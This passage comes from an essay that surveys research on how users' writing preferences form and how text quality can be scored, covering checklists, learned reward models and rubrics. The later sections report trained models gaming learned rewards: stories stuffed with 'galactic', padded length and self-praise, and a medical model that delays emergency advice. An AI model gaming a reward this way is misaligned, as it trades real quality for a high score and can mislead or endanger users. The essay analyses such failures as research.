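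The way a question is asked also changes how people weigh one attribute against another. In a problem about highway safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen that programme. A designer's estimate of how much a user cares about length compared with tone may likewise depend on whether the user picks between two drafts or says how short one would have to be to be as good as the other.

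*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews cases in which people prefer one option when they judge two side by side, but the other when they judge each alone. Chatbot users usually see one draft at a time, whereas researchers often ask people to compare two.

### Where preferences are stable

One objection is that hardly anyone has a settled opinion about a bet they have just seen, whereas someone who drinks coffee every morning can say how much milk they want before the cup arrives. Slovic limits the conclusion to options that are important, complex "and perhaps unfamiliar", such as careers and surgical treatments. Experience also seems to help. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A lawyer who has revised hundreds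 of contracts has had plenty of repetition and feedback, unlike someone writing their first eulogy.

The two casino bets also had the same average payoff. When options are this close, the wording of a question can easily decide which one people choose, but nobody would expect wording to make them prefer a bet that always loses. Similarly, a user may have no settled view on whether a job application should score 0.5 or 0.6 for formality but still reject slang however the question is worded, so that user's target is a range.

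### Criteria that change during grading

People who judge text written by language models provide more direct evidence. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) recruited nine practitioners who had built software on such models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. The participants used a tool called EvalGen to mark these outputs as good or bad and turn their criteria into automatic checks. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

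Five of the nine changed their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* items be proper nouns. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags, but two became unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said.

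These changes differ in kind. "#Nike" is an unforeseen case, and someone deciding how the rule applies to it may just be working out what they had wanted from the start. Relaxing "all" to "most" looks more like settling for what the model could do. In an attribute space, that would move the target towards the output and reduce steering error without improving the text. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about its own participants, some of whom dropped criteria after reviewing outputs. It asks how far they had changed their standards and how far they were reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

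Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not have settled the criteria, because people kept adapting them to the outputs, much as courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Their study is too small and short to establish this. Most participants also graded outputs for a task the researchers had supplied, so they had little stake in the result. Someone checking their own company's product might have firmer criteria.

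### Narrowing down and changing course

People seldom seem to change their minds outright when they write with a chatbot. For *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 75 people write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three models over at least eight turns. They found a genuine reversal of a preference in only four of the conversations.

In their account, wishes mostly become more specific. A user starts out wanting a poem with an animal in it and ends up wanting a haiku with a tabby cat. If $I_t$ is the set of requirements that the user has formed by turn $t$, then

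$$I_0 \subseteq I_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq I_T$$

When a user adds requirements over time, each one rules out some texts that were acceptable before. The user's target starts large and shrinks, rather than staying small and moving. The user may not yet have a requirement for an attribute they haven't mentioned.

Chat logs contain many revisions but rarely the reasons for them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict et al., 2026) grouped story requests from WildChat into 24,291 trees, each of which starts with one prompt and branches into edited versions of it. A model classified about 40% of the edits as changes to the plot and only 3.5% as changes to the genre or style, so an axis for formality would miss most of what these users were changing. A user who swaps one hero for another may have disliked the first story, or may have enjoyed it and want a second, in which case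 the first story met the user's original target and the edit reflects a new one.

What users focus on can also change. Participants in *OnGoal* (2025), which tested a tool for tracking goals in a conversation, often attended to the flow of the story while their goals were vague and to wording once their goals were specific. People's broader goals may also change over months, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, so a target learned from old conversations can go out of date.

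Models have trouble when a user changes a request during a dialogue. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into dialogues in which the user revises the request. Average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of replaced or withdrawn instructions grew. Giving models the correct final request helped, but they still did worse than when they received it in a single message. Dialogue length doesn't seem to be the cause, since *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that repeating turns without changing the request left accuracy about the same. The researchers scripted these changes, so the results don't show how often real users change their minds. They do suggest that an output may miss the user's current target because the model is still partly following an earlier request.

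### Users who were given a target

A user who can't say what they want may still have a target. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) studied how well people do when they are given one. They showed each participant a picture generated by an image model and asked them to reproduce it as closely as they could with the same model in five prompts. The model had already made the picture, so a participant's failure could not be explained by the model being unable to produce it. The study covered ten models, 277 participants and 554 goal pictures, and other people rated the results.

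Raters found 60% of attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The participants' descriptions did not explain every failure, since in 54% of cases judges thought the first prompt described the goal picture better than it described the picture the model produced from it.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement required knowing the target. They gave GPT-4o a participant's first prompt, without either picture, and had it write variations. With as many attempts as the participants had, GPT-4o achieved 52% of their improvement, measured from the first attempt to the best one. With 20 attempts, it achieved 87%. Much of the participants' apparent progress toward a target could therefore come from trying variations and keeping the best.

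A smaller study, which used text, showed 62 participants a news headline and a restyled version of it, and gave them five attempts to get a language model to turn the original into the restyled version. It used 118 goal headlines and five models, all from 2024. Raters were very satisfied with the result 17% of the time, and the last attempt was no more likely than chance to be closer to the goal than the first. Participants could not use words from the goal headline unless the original also contained them, since otherwise they could have dictated it. This rule makes the task harder than ordinary use, where someone who wants a particular word can ask for it. The 17% figure therefore probably underestimates how often users who know what they want can get it, but the image study had no such rule and its results were also poor. Frustration and long strings of revisions are therefore weak evidence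 that users had no target.

The target in these studies is a whole picture or headline. Vafa and colleagues use the ideal-point formula but measure distance by human judgements of similarity, so they need no axes or scores. Anything a rater notices can count, including a joke or a detail that no formula measures. But the ratings don't show whether a headline failed because it was too long or too stiff. The target is also stricter than what most users want, because a different but equally good headline would still count as a miss.

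### Choosing instead of describing

In another experiment, with 500 participants, Vafa and colleagues replaced rewriting prompts with choosing between pictures. After an initial prompt, participants saw two variations of their current picture in each round and could pick one or keep what they had. A second version used reinforcement learning with simulated users to decide how large the variations should be. The table shows the average gain in similarity to the goal from the first picture to the last, measured by a program designed to imitate human judgements.

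| Method | Pictures from ordinary captions | Geometric tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing a variation | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing a variation, with tuned sizes | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Choosing among tuned variations more than doubled the improvement. The image model was old, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a current model might follow a rewritten prompt much better. Participants had the goal in front of them, so the options can only have helped them express what they wanted, not decide it. So when users of a writing tool do better with options, we can't conclude that they had no target before seeing them.

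That caution applies to *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026). The system writes several versions of a text, finds the main ways the versions differ inside the model, and turns each into a labelled slider. Sixteen participants used it and a version with prompts only. They found the sliders less demanding and less frustrating, but rated their own success about the same with both. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. Some may have wanted a change only after seeing the slider, while others may already have wanted it but lacked a word for it.

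Other systems ask users questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) recruited 388 people for tasks in three domains: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which e-mail addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about invented examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

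Predictions based on questions were better than those based on paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, though the difference for the stolen bread was not statistically significant. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph. For e-mail addresses, predictions based on paragraphs were slightly worse than those made with no information about the person. This may be noise, but some people also described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu", probably because they hadn't thought of universities when writing.

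Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's preferences. People who had answered GPT-4's questions and people who had written a paragraph accepted similar proportions of the new cases. If people had constructed their preferences during the exchange, these proportions should have differed. However, the comparison is between groups, so individual shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

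An interview also helped in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), where people preferred feeds built from an interview with a language model to feeds they had described themselves. But a question only helps if the user can answer it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who wants "a unique tone" but can't say what kind, and finds out only after rejecting one essay as too emotional and another as too distant. They trained models to offer several options when a user's wishes are vague and to refine a single draft once those wishes are clear.

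In creative writing with simulated users, the best trained version of a small model, Qwen3-8B, uncovered 45.2% of the wishes that could distinguish the models, compared with 39.0% when the same model was only prompted to help. The simulated users could not state a wish until the model had mentioned or shown something close to it, so open questions were bound to do badly. The benefit for real people is less clear. In the study with 75 writers, 84% of those who used a trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model, a difference of one person in groups of about 25.

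*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes an easier way to give users something to react to. Before starting a long task, the model would produce a rough draft, such as an outline or a sample paragraph, for the user to correct.

### What a moving target can explain

Measuring first drafts against what users finally accept would reward a model for influencing its users. Suppose two people with the same taste ask for the same letter. One gets a first draft that scores 0.3 for formality and, after a few revisions, is happy with 0.4. The other gets a first draft that scores 0.7 and is happy with 0.6. Each draft is within 0.1 of the version its user accepted, but only because the draft influenced what the user accepted.

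If the point representing a user's intent can move anywhere after each draft, it fits every possible series of complaints and so explains none of them. It becomes informative when a theory limits how it can move. In Kim and colleagues' theory, for example, a user's wishes can become more specific but can't reverse. Only four of their 75 conversations contradicted this.

Representing intent as a point is also useful within a single turn. If a user types "less formal", we can check whether the next draft is less formal, regardless of what the user wanted earlier. This helps the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, because a person who asks for a rewrite already has a text to react to. Constructed preferences are a bigger problem for requests to write something new.

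Researchers could test how much the first draft matters by assigning it at random. They would give everyone the same writing task, start some people with a formal draft and others with a casual one, and let them revise until they were satisfied. If both groups finished at about the same formality, they probably had a target from the beginning, even if they couldn't have stated it. If each group stayed close to the formality of its first draft, the draft may have supplied much of the target, or people may have grown tired of revising. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could show each person a final text from the other group and ask which of the two they would rather send.

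## Qualities without an agreed measure

Formality can be scored with a crude formula, but wit and voice have no standard score. When a user asks for a wittier wedding speech or an essay with more voice, a designer can't place the draft on that axis or say how far it should move.

A quality such as wit may lack an agreed measure because nobody has built one yet, which only takes work to fix. Readers may also disagree about which texts are witty, so a single score would suit only some of them, though using several scores may solve this. Or readers may agree, but no list of measurable features could capture what they agree on. In that case, wit may never become an axis that a user can steer along.

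### Measures that nobody has built yet

Some qualities may lack only a good description. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one language model can convey a quality to another. The first model labels some texts according to a written instruction, such as to mark jokes that end with a surprise. The second model sees only the labelled texts and writes its guess at the instruction. The first model then labels new texts under each instruction. The more the two sets of labels agree, the more of the quality was conveyed.

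Spangher and colleagues did this for 1,270 criteria from areas such as humour, fiction and peer review, using 14 models of different sizes. For comparison, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. As the models became more capable, results on 321 criteria stopped improving at about the same level as for these rules. Many of the 321 concern a small part of a text, such as a setup followed by a punchline. Results on another 884 were still improving. These include qualities of a whole text, such as the coherence of a story's invented world. Results on the other 65 stopped improving below the level for the simple rules.

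Many qualities may lack a score only because nobody has needed one. Any new score would still need testing on readers, because two models can assign the same labels and people would still reject them. A criterion that can be put into words may also cover only part of what the user means, since a joke can end with a surprise and still not be funny.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, studied how much educated readers disagree. They had 53 people grade 300 papers by college freshmen, using nine possible grades. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers did not try to make them agree, because they wanted to see how opinions differ when nobody controls the grading.

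Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31. More than half the variability in the grades was either random or personal to the reader.

Diederich and colleagues studied qualities that have no agreed measure by applying factor analysis to readers instead of measures. Readers who like the same papers give highly correlated grades, so each factor represents a shared taste. The researchers found a substantial core of agreement about general merit, along with five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Flavour, roughly the personality that comes through in the writing, is the closest to what a user might call voice.

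These schools are a reason to give each kind of reader a separate score. Suppose two readers grade two drafts of an application essay, with invented grades from 1 to 9:

| Draft | Reader who values ideas | Reader who values mechanics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original argument, careless punctuation | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Familiar argument, perfect punctuation | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The two drafts have the same average score, so a model that turned one into the other would seem to have changed nothing. But each reader rates them four grades apart, and the readers disagree about which is better. If each school had its own score, a model could at least improve the draft by the standards of the person who asked.

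A model would first have to identify which school the user belongs to, and learn their taste from their reactions to drafts. The user's profession would be little help, because readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. Even then, five scores would miss the personal and random parts of the grades. The random part doesn't matter, because a reader who would grade the same paper differently tomorrow has no stable preference to capture. The personal part may be real taste, which would need a score fitted to that reader.

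Disagreement doesn't prevent anyone from building a very consistent score. If every pair of readers correlated at 0.31, the average grades from one panel of 53 would correlate with those from another such panel at

$$\frac{53 \times 0.31}{1 + 52 \times 0.31} \approx 0.96$$

But a panel's average would correlate with the grades of a single new reader at only about 0.55. An almost perfect measure of average opinion could therefore explain less than a third of the variation in what one user thinks.

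An earlier study points more towards agreement among readers. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) applied the same kind of analysis to 20 readers and 38 essays. They found a large general factor, meaning that the readers agreed considerably about which essays were good. They also found three weak group factors but warned that these might be due to chance.

Both studies found general agreement as well as signs of different schools, so they conflict less than they seem to. With only 38 essays, the correlation between two readers can easily be off by 0.2, so Torgerson and Green could hardly have distinguished a small school of thought from noise. Diederich and colleagues had 300 papers, which makes an error of even 0.1 unlikely. They also chose readers from very different fields, which probably made disagreement more visible.

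The disagreement is better established than the count of five factors, because the number of factors and their names depend partly on the analyst. In *What We Really Value*, Broad (2003) counted 89 kinds of criteria that writing teachers named when judging students' work. Of these, 46 concerned the text, 22 concerned matters not directly related to it, and 21 were other influences on the decision. Broad accused the 1961 study of trying to simplify and standardise judgements of writing. Haswell, who had once made a similar criticism, later defended Diederich's aims, arguing that the factors were meant to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences. The factors may likewise be more useful to a chatbot as questions to ask the user than as a finished set of axes.

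### Experts, general readers and models

Recent experiments on creative writing found a similar split between kinds of reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three language models to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 people trained in graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without being told which was which.

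The paper measures agreement with Cohen-style kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.41 means two readers agree on about 70% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.08 means they agree on 54%. The table gives the results for writing quality. The first two percentages are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

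| Texts by models | Readers | Chose the model's text | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | Trained writers | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted with examples | General readers | 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained on the author's books | Trained writers | 58% | 0.67 |
| Trained on the author's books | General readers | 70% | 0.12 |

When the models were only prompted, the two groups preferred opposite texts. A score fitted to general readers would have pushed the writing away from what the trained writers liked. It would not have served the general readers very well either, because a group can lean towards one kind of text while its members hardly agree on any particular pair. A kappa of 0.08 is close to what we would see if each person had a 57% chance of choosing the model's text on every pair.

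In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a closely related study, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked expert and lay judges to explain their choices. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery, while lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. So "better written" may refer to one axis for a novelist and another for someone who wants a story that is easy to follow.

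Agreement depends on the texts as well as the readers. The trained writers' kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when the models' texts changed, although the question stayed the same. Agreement also depends on how specific the question is. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of Korean essays all gave the models' essays higher average totals than the students'. But they agreed less about creativity and natural phrasing than about the total, and they ranked the models differently.

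Language models can agree with one another far more than people do when rating stories. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) reports agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the stories rather than between the judges. For qualities such as originality and surprise, the correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 among three language models and from 0.43 to 0.71 among non-expert readers.

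This consistency doesn't show that the models are right, because they may share preferences that people don't. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested language models on 4,729 human judgements of writing quality, most of them by experts. Without special training, the models did about as well as guessing, and especially badly when comparing a person's text with a model's. In one example, a model praised the emotional depth of a generated paragraph and preferred it to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may judge better.

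### Sibley's argument

Even if readers agreed about wit or grace, we couldn't define either quality by listing features, according to the philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Anyone with ordinary eyesight and intelligence can see that a line is curved or that a poem rhymes, and Sibley called such descriptions non-aesthetic. Seeing that the line is graceful or the poem moving also takes taste, and he called these descriptions aesthetic. He argued that no set of non-aesthetic features, however large, logically guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

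The claim is stronger than saying that grace has no neat definition, which is true of many ordinary concepts. "Square" has exact conditions, but "intelligent" has only a loose list of relevant abilities, such as learning quickly or playing chess well. None of these is essential to intelligence, but each counts only in its favour, and enough of them together are sufficient to call someone intelligent.

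According to Sibley, aesthetic terms don't work even in this looser way, because the same feature can count for or against a quality depending on its context. Pale colours and thin lines may make one drawing delicate and another insipid. Features can't establish that a quality is present, though he allowed that they can rule one out. For example, a picture painted entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. Writing seems to behave similarly. Short sentences can make a chase scene tense and a love letter cold, so a model can't make every text more moving by shortening its sentences.

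The features that best predict essay grades can themselves be judgements, unlike a count of words or clauses. In *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, Thompson predicted readers' overall grades for 36 college papers from several kinds of features. Six features explained 91% of the variation in grades, and two of these, unsupported statements and errors of reasoning, explained about 82% on their own. Two readers had identified these errors by judging the papers and discussing their disagreements.

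One feature, the number of clauses per main clause, needed much less judgement. More subordinate clauses raised the predicted grade in the first set of papers but lowered it when Thompson repeated the analysis on 29 others. With samples this small, the reversal may be chance, and a grade for a critical review isn't a purely aesthetic judgement. But Sibley's argument would lead us to expect such a reversal.

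Peter Kivy replied to Sibley in 1973 that some aesthetic terms do have conditions of the usual kind. His main example was "unified", as applied to music. If Kivy is right, Sibley's claim may hold for "delicate" but fail for "well organised", and a designer would have to examine each quality separately.

The 65 criteria that Spangher and colleagues could not convey to a second model come closest to an experimental test. They include "comic voice", and many depend on identity or on a community's shared references. Neither giving the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 nor adding a much more capable model, GPT-5.6, helped. For 37 of the 65, Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of these. In one study, annotators agreed on the target of a satirical meme with a kappa of 0.72.

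People can apparently recognise some qualities that these models can't convey in words, even when the instructions can use aesthetic terms. This doesn't prove that Sibley was right, since a better speaker or listener might succeed. The human studies also used different texts, and sometimes concepts that were only similar. If Sibley's problem were widespread, we would expect more than 65 out of 1,270, although criteria that somebody has already named and described are probably easier to put into words than most.

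### What a function from text to quality would give

Sibley accepted that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic ones, and the best reply to him starts there. A poem can't become less moving while every word, and everything about how people read it, stays the same. If all the other features together determine the quality, then some function maps those features to it. We may be unable to write that function down, but a model with billions of parameters might learn it from examples.

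The function would need more than the text as input. Kendall Walton argued in 1970 that a work's aesthetic qualities depend partly on the category in which people perceive it. A rhyming couplet can be charming in a birthday card and grotesque in a letter of condolence. Broad's teachers also used criteria that were not about the text. And since readers disagree, the function must include the reader:

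$$\text{quality} = f(\text{text}, \text{occasion}, \text{reader})$$

The claim that such a function exists is very weak, because an endless table giving a wit score for every combination of text, occasion and reader would satisfy it. The useful question is whether a model can learn a good approximation from a realistic number of ratings.

It can do so to some extent. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a prompt and others vote. The most common design for such a learned score gives each story $A$ a number $r_A$ and assumes that

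$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the votes as well as possible. On 2,480 newer pairs, the best learned scores picked the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best model judge without this training. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues learned a score from professional writers' edits of AI-generated paragraphs. Experienced writers agreed with its choices between new drafts 66% of the time.

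These scores are useful for choosing between drafts, but a user can't easily use them to direct specific changes. In the formula above, a difference of 1 between two stories means that the higher one should win 73% of the time, so the score measures popularity among a particular group of voters. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a clever twist or surprising humour, while many losing stories were dry or confusing. A story can gain a point for any of these reasons, so if a user asks for more humour and the score goes up by 1, the story may only have a better twist.

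Someone could instead collect ratings of humour alone. A score learned from them would be about the right quality, and the user wouldn't need to know how it worked. A model could write twenty versions of the wedding speech and keep the one with the highest score. Humour would then be a usable axis if the score stayed accurate for the texts the model produced, including those unlike any of the rated texts.

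Sibley imagined a person without taste who collected rules of thumb from other people's judgements. That person might often say the right thing but could never be confident, because a slight change in the object could make the rules fail. A learned score has a similar weakness. It predicts well on texts like those it was fitted to, but training a model to raise the score produces texts increasingly unlike them.

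### When the learned score becomes the target

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning, with the learned story score from *LitBench* as the only reward. They tested the model at intervals on a separate creative-writing benchmark.

The learned score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the benchmark result peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmark relies on a model judge, so a four-point drop isn't conclusive evidence that people would like the stories less. But a user who asked for a quiet story about a funeral would surely notice that the word was out of place.

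Selecting stories by an imprecise score doesn't have to lower their quality. Suppose a score is the sum of a story's quality and an unrelated error, and both vary equally. If a program picks a story that scores 2 points above average, we should expect its quality to be 1 point above average and the other point to be error. Quality falls only if the search finds errors that grow faster than quality does, or that come at its expense. According to *POLARIS* (2026), one reason this happens in training is that a learned score can become outdated as the model's writing moves away from the texts the score was fitted to.

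Excessive length is a common error of this kind. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained on a learned writing score produced texts about 50% longer than a version trained on examples, and the explanations and self-praise it appended were more than three times as long. *RLMR* (2025) reports a similar increase in length, and that the model became worse at following instructions while its writing score rose. In an attribute space, such a model would miss the user's length target to score higher on the quality axis.

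Removing one known error doesn't solve the problem. Fein and colleagues found that about 65% of the winning stories in their data were longer than the losing ones, so they removed pairs until length no longer gave an advantage. The resulting score still led to the galactic stories.

In a second experiment, with a model playing a counsellor, Baldo and colleagues tried to correct a learned score more directly. After training on a score fitted to psychologists' preferences, the model had begun about 60% of its replies with "Okay" and developed other habits. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply avoided these habits, then refitted the score. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained the counsellor on the new score, the model's benchmark results again rose and then fell, and it developed mostly different habits. A score's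 accuracy on existing texts is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work as a training target.

A method that changed the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent outputs and looked for bad habits that the score seemed to reward. It could then add a penalty for one of them:

$$\text{reward} = \text{learned score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalised habits in the text}$$

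| Reward for the story writer | Best benchmark result | Result after 200 steps | Average learned score, steps 150 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Learned score with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The stories with the lower learned score did better on the benchmark. The method can react to a habit only after it appears, and it depends on another model to identify the habit as bad. Its advantage is that this model evaluates many outputs together. Each story about a galactic empire may be excellent, but a score calculated from one story at a time can't reflect that all the others have the same setting.

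## Alternatives to a single point

Suppose a job applicant submits a draft and asks, "Make this cover letter sound more like me, but shorter." Length can be scored reliably, but none of the benchmark's four attributes corresponds to "like me", and the right direction would differ between users. A designer could represent this request as a list of yes-or-no questions, a position in a space learned from people's choices, or samples of the applicant's own writing, instead of as a point among named attributes.

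### Checklists

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions about a model's responses. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. This instruction becomes eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether each is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. The model's score is the share of all the questions answered yes.

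A question can cover things that no formula measures, such as whether the e-mail about a training session now mentions the Monday meeting.

Checklists also help people agree. Three experts judged five models' answers to 50 of the instructions. When they gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 5, their agreement on which of two answers was better had a kappa of only 0.28. When they answered the checklist questions, kappa rose to 0.53. The experts always gave the overall grades first, so some of the improvement may come from knowing the answers better the second time.

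Splitting an instruction into questions doesn't remove every vague word. One instruction is to create a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, and one of the questions split from it is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people don't agree on what "helpful" means.

A checklist also doesn't show how far a text departs from the instruction. The answer is no whether one of the ten reviews runs to two sentences or all ten fill a page. These questions cover only what the instruction explicitly asks for. In the attribute space, a tester can at least notice that a text has become more formal, but a checklist would show this only if someone had thought to include a question about formality.

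### Sequences and conditions

Some requests have a structure that a plain list can't capture. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) collected 1,150 instructions for *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. Many contain a sequence of tasks, a choice between branches, or nested branches. One is to describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The researchers also examined 300 everyday and 300 professional requests from a chat service. The everyday requests had a fairly simple structure, while the professional ones included conditions and nested conditions.

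In their scoring, a question can depend on others:

$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \,\in\, \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

Here $r_q$ is the answer to question $q$ on its own, and Dep($q$) is the set of questions it depends on. The final answer $r'_q$ is yes only if the answers to $q$ and to every question in Dep($q$) are yes. Suppose a shop wants a bad review answered with an apology of under 80 words and a good one with a thank-you note. If the model mistakes a bad review for a good one and writes a 30-word thank-you note, it gets no credit for staying under 80 words, because that limit was for the apology. This rule raised agreement with people's comparisons of responses from 0.574 to 0.614. Asking a model judge for one overall score reached only 0.512.

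A checklist can represent preferences that interact if its questions can include conditions. For the user with the apology e-mails, one question is enough: "Is the apology either short and warm or long and formal?" The same question also works for someone who dislikes everything in between. However, whoever writes the checklist has to know about the interaction already.

### Training on a checklist

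To train a model on a checklist, a designer has to turn the answers into one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. One version of their reward adds up the criteria:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that fails only the essential one gets 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. An answer that fails only the important and optional ones gets the same score, so a model can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting less important ones.

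In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the sum. The table shows how models trained on different ratings did on 1,000 clinical conversations, which the researchers graded with rubrics written by doctors.

| What the judge used to rate answers in training | Score |
|---|---|
| The prompt only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
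| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A test scored with rubrics favours models trained on rubrics, but rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a particular prompt requires. The benchmark's four attributes may share this weakness, since they are also fixed for every request.

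*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a model can satisfy more criteria while its answers get worse. Training on summed criteria for medical consultations raised coverage by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its level without this training. One answer didn't advise seeking emergency care until after 2,000 characters. The same judge scored both qualities, so leniency can't explain why one score rose and the other fell. Two judges from different model families, neither shown a rubric, also preferred the model without this training, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

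*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. A likely cause is that the rubric omitted some of the ways an answer can be bad. Mistakes in checking the criteria probably explain little of the reversal, because the judges were strong 2026 models.

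Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into smaller dimensions and found that some dimension scores fell steadily as the total rose, because training favoured the dimensions with many criteria. They report more stable improvements when answers are compared on each dimension separately. The falling scores support Chang and colleagues' complaint that a single score can hide a harmful shift.

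If two criteria overlap, summing them also counts the same quality twice. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested whether verdicts on two criteria were still correlated after accounting for an answer's overall quality. Among the most similarly worded pairs, the share that were still correlated was 3 to 12 percentage points higher than chance would produce. Without that adjustment, the overlap can be much greater. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) concludes that its five criteria probably measure only two or three underlying factors.

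Merging similar criteria has risks too. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model writes criteria from the viewpoint of several roles, and a program deletes only exact duplicates. If several roles independently stress similar things, the repetition may show that those things matter, and a model that merged the criteria could make mistakes. But deleting only exact duplicates leaves in conflicting criteria, so there may be no answer that fully satisfies them all.

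### Learning the axes from choices

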